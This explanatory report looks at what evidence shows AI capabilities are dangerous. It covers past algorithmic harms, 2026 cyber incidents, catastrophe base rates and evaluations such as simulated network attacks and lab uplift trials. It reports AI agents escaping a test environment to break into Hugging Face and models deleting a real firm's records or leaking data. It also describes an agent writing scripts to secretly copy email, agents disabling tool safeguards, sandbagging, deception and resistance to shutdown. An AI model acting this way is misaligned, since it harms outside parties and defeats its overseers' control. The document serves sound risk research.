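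The model was AI by most definitions, because it learned from past applications, but it was only one of several causes. It influenced whom officials investigated. Under the authority's reading of the law, a missing signature could then leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros. Officials also pursued many families through investigations of childminding agencies that did not depend on the model. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed civil servants, ministers, legislators and judges. Compensation has cost billions of euros, but the damage does not meet SB 53's threshold for a single incident because it came from thousands of separate decisions.

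On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, found that a technician had failed to copy new code onto one of the firm's eight servers. A disused function on that server kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. The software was the immediate cause, though poor checks at the firm let the mistake through. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so few people would call it AI, and the loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold.

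In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, wiping out hundreds of billions of dollars on paper, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. US regulators traced the fall to an investor who was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts when investors were already nervous. The seller's program matched its sales to recent trading volume and ignored the price. Other firms' programs passed the contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Most of these programs followed fixed rules. The cause remains in dispute, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and nobody has established that lasting losses exceeded $1 billion.

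Content ranking has been linked to far graver harm. Social media companies use machine learning to predict which posts will hold a user's attention, and show those posts first. In 2017 Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred there, and Amnesty International argued in 2022 that the company's ranking systems had amplified that hatred.

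Facebook's ranking was certainly AI, and the killings in Myanmar far exceeded 50 deaths, but it is hard to show that the ranking caused them. Soldiers did the killing, the army ran its own propaganda accounts, and nobody knows how many people would have died if Facebook had shown the newest posts first. Researchers tested that change on consenting users in the United States for three months around the 2020 election. The users spent less time on the site, but their political attitudes barely changed. This is poor evidence about Myanmar, where Facebook was many people's main source of news and the company had few moderators who could read Burmese, but it does show why the deaths cannot simply be attributed to the algorithm.

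### Dangerous skill, and scale with misplaced trust

A tester looking for hazardous abilities would have found nothing alarming in the benefits model or Knight's trading software. These systems caused harm because they affected many people or acted very fast, while the people in charge trusted them too much or could not intervene in time. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related tendency, automation bias, in which people trust a system's results without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts them.

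An ordinary error rate does more harm at a larger scale. Suppose a caseworker handles 500 files a year and wrongly flags 2% of them. This causes trouble for ten families, and a colleague may notice the mistakes. A model with the same error rate, applied to a million files, wrongly flags 20,000 families. If training has led the model to give foreign citizens higher risk scores, its errors will repeatedly fall on them.

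Improving a system affects these two forms of danger differently. A protein-design program becomes more useful to an attacker as it improves. A more accurate benefits model would have flagged fewer innocent parents, although officials might have trusted it more and questioned its remaining mistakes less. Content ranking belongs partly to both groups, since it operates on an enormous scale and can do more harm as it gets better at holding attention.

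The two kinds of system therefore need different evidence. For a protein-design program, the main questions are what it can do, who can get it and what else an attacker would need. For a benefits model, an auditor would ask how many people it affects, how often it is wrong, whether staff can overrule it and how quickly a person can appeal. An auditor could have asked these questions in 2013 and found citizenship among the model's inputs before any family had lost money. Danger from scale and misplaced trust can be as easy to see in advance as danger from a model's abilities, but testing those abilities alone will not reveal it.

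### What "narrow" still separates

The biological tools can count as either narrow or general-purpose AI, depending on the description. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe them as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes some of them as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt them to many tasks within biology. One of these adaptable models designed a heavily modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria and not people.

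General-purpose models are also uneven in ability. Transformer predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. A general-purpose language model that is excellent at finding software flaws but poor at planning a holiday would fit that description. Its weakness at other tasks would not matter to an attacker who only wants to find software flaws.

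General-purpose models can also operate the narrow ones. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience predicts that people will soon put biological questions to AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using other software. The agents would run specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining agents with these tools could create risks that neither technology presents to the same degree alone. Agents might let less skilled people use the tools, and might help experts design something more harmful than they could before.

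Language-model agents may now do some of the work that narrow tools leave to people, which weakens the argument that these tools are safe because people have to do everything else. The direct evidence is still limited. RAND tested whether agents could pick the right biological tool for a task, and whether they could navigate the code of two tools and perform basic operations. The Frontier Model Forum interprets the results as showing that agents can already do these first steps. These steps are far from producing a working weapon, and the tests did not involve making anything in a laboratory.

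The distinction is still useful for deciding how to guard a system. A language model receives requests in words, so its developer can train it to refuse some of them, whereas a protein-design program may receive only a sequence, without anything indicating the user's purpose. Zakaria adds that many biological tools need only modest computing power and open data, so limiting sales of advanced chips would do little to stop people building them. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that AI agents can ignore or disable a tool's built-in safeguards, and warns that agents may increasingly be able to recreate parts of a restricted tool from published research.

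Developers of narrow biological tools have so far added few safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards on 95% of the most advanced language models it covered, but only 1.4% of biological models that are not language models. Many of those models may not need safeguards, since the RAND researchers saw no need for immediate action on about half of the 57 tools they rated. Missing safeguards are harder to excuse in the eight open-source tools with Red ratings, because developers cannot add them to copies that people have already downloaded.

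## What harm has AI done so far, and what does the absence of a catastrophe show?

No public report ties any of these biological tools to an attack. People who doubt warnings about AI often point out that the technology as a whole has not caused a catastrophe either, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and hundreds of millions of people now use it or a rival chatbot. That is nearly right, although a theft in October 2026 complicates it. Four years without a catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

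### Whether any event has crossed the threshold

On 29 October 2026 thieves stole about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. According to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026), they had spent months getting into employees' computers, and they used Binance's own internal AI tool to reach the machines of two more engineers. By Binance's preliminary count, about $2.85 billion of the cryptocurrency was frozen or intercepted. The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* (2026) puts the net loss at $3.6 billion. Binance also says it had recovered 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, which fits the other figures only if the 98% includes coins the company replaced from its own funds.

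The theft is well above $1 billion, and SB 53 counts loss of property as well as damage to it. It is much less clear whether AI caused the theft. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the other stages needed no language model. Those stages involved a fake recruiter, an infected file and overly broad permissions. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) blames a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. The same group stole $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, so it could already steal on this scale before the 2026 models existed. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs, infers from the group's novel techniques that it now makes ample use of AI. He may be right, but the theft might still have succeeded without AI.

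The Binance theft is therefore the closest case so far. The loss was above the threshold and AI played a documented part, but there is no evidence that the part was necessary. Under SB 53, a model need only "materially contribute" to the damage, and contributing to one stage among several might be enough. However, people were directing the tool, so the theft seems to fall outside the law's full definition for the same reason as the imaginary gang's $2 billion theft. The tool probably mattered more for its access inside Binance than for any rare skill. If so, testing the model's abilities would not have predicted the theft.

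No publicly known incident involving a general-purpose model has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. Military use is the most likely exception, because armies disclose little about it. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants and possible targets. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Lavender was a narrow system rather than a general-purpose model, and officers approved the strikes.

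People have also blamed AI for large failures that it does not seem to have caused. In November 2026, outages disrupted Microsoft, US air traffic control, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, said on television that a contact believed a superintelligence could be responsible, though Mullin said he was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) attributes them to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* suggests that companies broke their own systems by rushing out updates to keep ahead of AI-assisted attackers. That would make AI an indirect cause, but the article gives no evidence that this happened in any particular outage.

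### Fraud, sexual images and deaths

General-purpose AI has done a good deal of damage below the threshold, mostly through many separate events. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated likenesses of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. About 40 frauds of that size would add up to $1 billion, but each would still count separately under SB 53. Nobody has a reliable total for AI-assisted fraud, partly because victims often cannot tell what software the criminals used.

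Sexual images are a clearer case, because the model itself makes the harmful material. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Without Grok, some users would have turned to other software, but few would have produced images so quickly or posted them so easily to a large social network.

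The evidence about deaths is harder to interpret. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT over several months. Both families sued, as several others have since. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

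The transcripts in such cases are better evidence than OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of mental illness, because they record what the chatbot told a particular person before he died. But they cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot. A court can decide whether a company was negligent in one case, but measuring the overall effect of chatbots would require comparing similar people who did and did not use them.

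### Spies, criminals and agents under test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI in a campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* notes that the company thought the hackers very likely belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic said the AI did most of the work and people stepped in at a few points. The hackers got into only a small number of the targets, and Anthropic published no estimate of the loss, so the campaign is better evidence of what a model can do for an attacker than of the damage AI has done.

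The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to, track or insure against cyberattacks. Most reported sharp increases in attacks in October 2026, many between 30% and 100%, and tended to blame AI tools. Sophos and Huntress reported no increase over the previous year. Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents than in October 2025, but the number of severe ones stayed level. The survey is good evidence that attacks have become more frequent, but weaker evidence about total damage, because it counted incidents rather than losses and many of the companies sell protection against the attacks they describe.

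Some of the damage is better documented. The FBI found that hackers had used ARTEX, a freely available AI security-testing tool, to steal personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to Enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek summary of a Washington Post article. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's national computer emergency team warned of AI-assisted attacks that had set off unauthorised payments. TechRadar mentions breaches at the US Central Intelligence Agency and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, but the attackers do not appear to have obtained the most sensitive information in either case.

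In all these cases a person chose the target. But in July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full control of one. IBTimes UK reports that the break-in exposed a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging, and that some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI said that customer data, products and services were unaffected. It noticed the activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended.

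Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* lists four incidents involving Anthropic's models, which the company disclosed between July and September. In each, the company had mistakenly left a model under test connected to the internet. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on another organisation's system. Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. A research model got into unrelated accounts before stopping, and Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems then installed. OpenAI also revealed in September that its agents had probed US government websites, including a Medicare portal.

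Counts of such incidents have risen quickly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Part of the increase may reflect greater attention to the subject after the Hugging Face attack. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that companies had recorded tens of thousands of incidents involving agents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Marcus reasonably asks about the rest, but a large total is not very informative when it mixes trivial events with serious ones. In November, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

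### Near misses or ordinary security failures

A near miss is an event that causes little damage but follows part of the path to a much larger one. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack in those terms, calling it "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world", as quoted in AND Magazine's *Part 2*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that significant loss of control is already happening, so far only in cyberspace, and could easily happen in financial markets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents behaving similarly could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

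Others see the incidents as ordinary security failures. An October Bloomberg editorial, published in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, attributes them more to flaws in oversight and engineering than to mysterious new abilities. It recommends well-known remedies such as better isolation and continuous monitoring. It adds that hackers who used AI relied on faster or more sophisticated versions of traditional methods.

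Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, which followed a logical route to an outside server. He argues that journalists then repeated a flattering story that made the industry's products sound powerful, and he scorns commentators who described the agents as founding civilisations. He also points out that METR, the research group that investigated the agents' behaviour, worked from a narrow timeline supplied by OpenAI and did not assess the company's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in.

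Higgins is persuasive about the agents' motives. Agents that hack to get a high score on a hacking test are doing roughly what their training rewarded, and their messages to one another are poor evidence that they had formed a society. But he has not shown that the agents lacked a dangerous capability. He says that either OpenAI had permitted the access or its guardrails were badly designed. If the guardrails were at fault, the agents were still able to exploit the mistake and then break into a second company. Weak guardrails and strong agents together explain the break-in better than either alone.

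An incident that involved engineering flaws can still be a near miss. When two aircraft nearly collide, investigators usually find a mistake by a pilot or a controller, but they still ask what prevented the collision. If an alarm sounded and both crews turned away, the defences worked. But the aircraft may have missed each other by chance, in which case the same mistake could kill everyone on board next time.

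The defences did little to limit the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI's isolation failed, and OpenAI noticed the intrusion only after it was over. The damage stayed small mainly because the agents were looking for information about the test's scoring and had no reason to destroy anything. A criminal might have directed the same agents toward other aims. The Anthropic cases are more mixed, since one model backed off on its own while another deleted a real company's records.

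The July attack therefore came close to being a much more damaging break-in. It is weaker evidence for Amodei's scenario, in which agents would have to spread through millions of computers with different defences and survive attempts to remove them. The agents at Hugging Face did neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of that risk "unusually ambiguous". The report appeared in February, before the summer's incidents.

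Near misses also deserve careful examination because people tend to find them reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged a manager whose project had escaped disaster by luck almost as favourably as one whose project had gone well. They also found that people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices. NASA's engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals on several space shuttle flights, and each safe landing had made the damage seem more acceptable, before a seal failed and destroyed Challenger in 1986.

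### What four quiet years can show

Suppose that nobody counts Binance, so the record contains no AI-caused catastrophe. A simple calculation shows how much this proves. If catastrophes happen at random, at a constant average rate of r a year, then:

probability of no catastrophe in T years = e^(−rT)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Statisticians commonly treat a rate as implausible if it would produce a record with no catastrophes less than 5% of the time. The expression equals 0.05 when rT is about 3, so the highest plausible rate, called the 95% upper bound, is about 3/T. Doctors use the same rule of thumb when no cases of a side effect appear in a drug trial.

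ChatGPT had been public for four years by the end of November 2026. The upper bound is therefore 3/4 = 0.75 catastrophes a year, or one every 16 months. Four years without a catastrophe make a rate of one a year implausible, but a rate of one every two years is still compatible with the record, because four years would then pass without a catastrophe about 14% of the time.

The record for newer models is much shorter. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so by December people had about eight months' experience with models of its class. With no catastrophe in two-thirds of a year, the upper bound is 4.5 a year. Hardly anyone believes the true rate is anywhere near that high, but eight months is too short to show that it is lower. Evidence for a lower rate has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of the models or knowledge of the defences.

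If the Binance theft does count, the record is one event in four years, which gives a best single estimate of 0.25 events a year and raises the upper bound to about 1.2. The classification of this one theft therefore changes the upper bound more than another year without an event would.

Bayes' theorem shows how far someone should change their mind, which an upper bound does not. It compares how probable each hypothesis made what happened. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI poses no risk of catastrophe and that catastrophes happen at an average rate of 0.1 a year, or one a decade. Four years without a catastrophe were certain if there is no risk, and had a probability of e^(−0.4), or about 67%, if the rate is 0.1. The new odds are therefore 1 to 0.67, or about 60:40 in favour of no risk.

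Four years without a catastrophe lower this person's estimate of the chance of one in the coming year only from 4.8% to 3.8%. They would need about 29 such years before they could be 95% confident that there was no risk. Eight months without a catastrophe would move them only to about 52:48.

The same four years would be strong evidence against a second view that predicted one catastrophe a year on average. On that view, the probability of four years without one is under 2%, so even odds between the two views would have moved to about 98:2 against it. Anyone who expected frequent disasters by now should therefore have changed their mind, but the four years are only weak evidence against expecting a rare one.

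### Changing conditions and successful prevention

Both calculations assume a constant rate, which makes a quiet 2023 as informative about 2027 as a quiet 2026. That gives the early years too much weight. Suppose instead that the risk doubles every year and has now reached 0.1. The rates over the four years would then be 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, which add up to less than 0.19. The probability of four quiet years would be about 83%, and the even bet would move only to 55:45. The rate for the coming year would be 0.2, twice the rate in the first version of the bet.

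The doubling is invented, but both capability and exposure are changing. Early ChatGPT could not run a hacking campaign. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026) reports that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-day flaws in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month a year earlier. That count includes attacks made without AI, so it shows only that defenders face more attacks of this kind. ARTEX is a clearer example of increased exposure. Its developer took it off the code-sharing site GitHub in October after reports of criminal use, but could not retrieve the copies people had already made.

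The record may also show little harm partly because some incidents go unnoticed. Business Standard's *How AI-assisted cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure* describes cases in which AI agents, during research and evaluation, exceeded their permissions and opened business records containing personal information. The businesses learned of this only because the AI companies disclosed it. Fifty deaths would be much harder to overlook than a copied file, but investigators could still miss AI's part in them.

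Another difficulty is that successful prevention looks like a false alarm. In the 1990s many computer programs stored the year as two digits, and programmers feared that machines would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated, although successful repairs would have produced the same result.

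Countries that prepared late for the year-2000 computer bug and spent much less, such as Italy, came through about as well as the United States, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from fixes that international suppliers had already made. In IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, the cybersecurity journalist Nicole Perlroth rejects the comparison between the year-2000 scare and AI. She was responding to a former government hacker's account of AI agents that stole and locked a company's files in 14 minutes. Nobody has independently verified his account.

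AI developers can argue that their safeguards have prevented harm. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked people who tried to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. If some of them would otherwise have succeeded, the safeguards partly explain the absence of a catastrophe, and it would be a mistake to remove them because none has happened. But blocking a request doesn't necessarily prevent an attack, and Anthropic has an interest in presenting its safeguards as effective. Unless someone can compare protected with unprotected targets, or learn what blocked users did next, people who credit prevention can explain any outcome, because they can attribute a year without a disaster to the safeguards and treat a disaster as proof that the warnings were right.

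### When warnings fail

Sceptics are therefore entitled to trust a person less after each warning that doesn't come true. Suppose one forecaster says every year that there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in the next twelve months, and another says 5%. If four years pass without a catastrophe, the first forecaster's estimates gave that outcome a probability of about 6%, and the second's gave it about 81%. Someone who began by trusting both equally should now favour the second by about 13 to 1.

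Some warnings about AI have failed in this way. Before the 2024 elections, many commentators predicted a flood of AI-generated disinformation. In December 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. Meta was assessing its own platforms, and fact-checkers see only a fraction of what people post, but the share was far lower than the warnings had led people to expect.

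A forecast is easier to score if it has a date and a number. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, estimated in September 2026 that humans had a 4% chance of catastrophically losing control of AI within one year and a 15% chance within three. He admits that the figures are subjective judgements, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* (2026). A year without such a loss of control would barely count against his forecast, since he gave it a probability of 96%. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a 20% chance that problems with AI's goals would make normal life impossible within a year, so a year in which that didn't happen would count more against his forecast.

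Low-probability warnings can also be discredited, but only in large numbers. If people issued a hundred unrelated warnings and correctly gave each a 4% chance of coming true, about four would. The chance that none would is less than 2%, so if none did, that would suggest the warnings had been exaggerated. Warnings about AI are rarely unrelated, however. Forecasts that all assume AI will soon be able to improve itself will tend to fail together, and should count as little more than one.

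Amodei's warning about a botnet needs a different test, because he said that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet, not that one would. Even if no such botnet has appeared by September 2027, he may have been right about the capability, and someone would have to check what the agents of 2027 can do. A failed forecast is also evidence mostly against the reasoning that produced it. The poor record of predictions about election disinformation is a good reason to expect less from the next prediction about AI propaganda, but it is hardly a reason to doubt that a model can find flaws in software, which a tester can check by giving it software to search.

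## What can show that a capability is dangerous before anyone is harmed?

A tester can check whether a model finds software flaws, but showing that this ability would lead to serious harm is much harder, because nobody can cause a catastrophe as an experiment. People can still know about some dangers in advance. For instance, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon, an example Bommasani and colleagues mention, explode to know that it is dangerous. But nobody yet understands AI the way physicists understood nuclear weapons.

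### What AI has in place of physics

In 1945 US physicists trusted the simpler of their two bomb designs so much that the United States dropped a bomb of that design on Hiroshima without first testing a complete one. They had measured how uranium atoms split, and a well-established theory let them predict an explosion from those measurements. Nuclear predictions were sometimes wrong. In 1954 designers correctly predicted that a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll would explode, but they underestimated the size of the explosion. They expected it to release as much energy as about six million tons of TNT, and it released about 15 million, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react.

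No comparable theory connects how a company trains a model to what the model will be able to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on a narrow task and were surprised to find that the models then misbehaved in many unrelated situations. The researchers wrote that a mature science would be able to predict such results. Bommasani and colleagues also concede that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science, which is why they want policymakers to draw on many kinds of evidence.

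Some links in a threat model rest on settled science. Epidemiologists know a lot about how smallpox spreads, and a working exploit works on any device that has the flaw. The uncertain part is usually whether an AI model would help someone obtain the virus or the exploit. The equivalent question about nuclear weapons couldn't be answered from physics either. In 1964, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. About three years later, they had a design that experts considered credible. The laboratory could learn this only by watching people try, and the best studies of AI and biological weapons take the same approach.

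### Knowledge tests and expert probing

The easiest evidence to gather comes from asking a model questions. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. This shows that the model can supply knowledge that few people have, but not that a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or be able to physically carry out the experiments.

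A score can overstate a model's knowledge if the questions and answers were in its training data. Private questions reduce this problem. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an OpenAI test that asks a model to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. Test questions can also be tidier than ordinary lab work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that tests built from the figures in scientific papers may miss failed experiments and ambiguous images.

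A score can also be too low because the model refused to answer or the tester asked only once. A model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

Expert probing, or red-teaming, can show more, because a specialist can ask follow-up questions and judge whether an answer would work. Google, for example, asked specialists to assess its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about weapons of mass destruction. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that these exercises usually end as soon as the model produces something harmful, so nobody learns whether a person could have used it. They add that red-teamers rarely check what a determined person could have found with a search engine. Without that comparison, an alarming answer doesn't show how much risk the model adds.

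### A simulated attack on a company network

Simulations are more informative for hacking than for biology, because a model can carry out the whole attack itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper that reuses AISI's results, describes the aim as stealing data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, in which the attacker has to explore the network, steal passwords and move from one computer to another. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

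AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI's testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which had no staff defending it and lacked some common security software. The model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but can't say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

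The lack of defenders matters more than the seven failed attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who makes five attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But on a defended network, the first clumsy attempt might alert staff, who could lock the attacker out. The simulation is therefore strong evidence of danger to a small firm with neglected software and weaker evidence of danger to a large bank.

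Mythos Preview failed a second AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, so AISI warned that the failure didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. This caution was justified. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that by 13 May Mythos had completed Cooling Tower and had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. The improvement on The Last Ones could be chance, but the earlier failure on Cooling Tower did not mark a lasting limit.

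Results also depend on how long testers let a model work. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with more. A tester who set a lower limit could have missed the ability.

A successful attack in a test proves more about a model's abilities than a failed one. It shows that the model can carry out the attack under the test's conditions, although those may be easier than real ones. If the attack fails, the model may still be able to carry it out with different tools, instructions or budget.

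### A laboratory trial with beginners

Making a biological weapon usually requires a person to do laboratory work, so the best evidence of danger comes from a controlled trial of uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than with the tools they already had. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

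Participants were told what to produce but not how. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and make a virus not known to cause disease. Together, these tasks represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

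Other measurements suggested some benefit. About 69% of the people with AI grew cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they tended to do so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks, including two simpler exercises, in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that it helps at all is about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than the main comparison. The 5.2% and 6.6% are not proof that chatbots are useless to a would-be attacker, nor is the 1.4 proof that they help. The trial is much better evidence that the models did not make these beginners many times more successful.

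The trial's relevance to later models depends on why AI helped so little. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that are hard to describe. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had also frequently given wrong advice. They report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. The trial is therefore weak evidence about current models if bad advice was the main obstacle, but its result will stay relevant for longer if the main obstacle was manual skill.

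Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They may be right about someone with a little training. But more than 90% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, so learning even basic skills can be a serious obstacle for a beginner.

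The result also surprised the people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Hong and colleagues report that these forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%. Expert judgement is therefore a poor substitute for the physics that bomb designers could rely on.

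AI helped beginners far more when all the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems, some of which took many hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so the difference probably comes largely from the tasks. A novice can succeed on a written test by copying the model's answer, which isn't possible when the task is to work with living cells. On the written tests, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help.

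### Evidence from real use

Evidence from real use avoids the artificial conditions of a test. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, showed that AI agents could get into a real company, not just a practice target. But this evidence often arrives only after some damage, and it can be hard to interpret. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, Anthropic found researchers using Claude to plan mutations that might help bird flu spread among mammals. But legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics. Records of what people attempted also don't necessarily show how much AI helped. In an alleged plot in India to make the poison ricin, it is unclear whether the chatbots' answers were useful.

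### What "weakly plausible" means

Evidence about loss of control is harder to gather, because it concerns what an AI system would do when people could no longer reliably direct it. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to this, such as deceiving people strategically, resisting shutdown and copying itself to other computers. They concluded from this evidence that loss of control is "weakly plausible".

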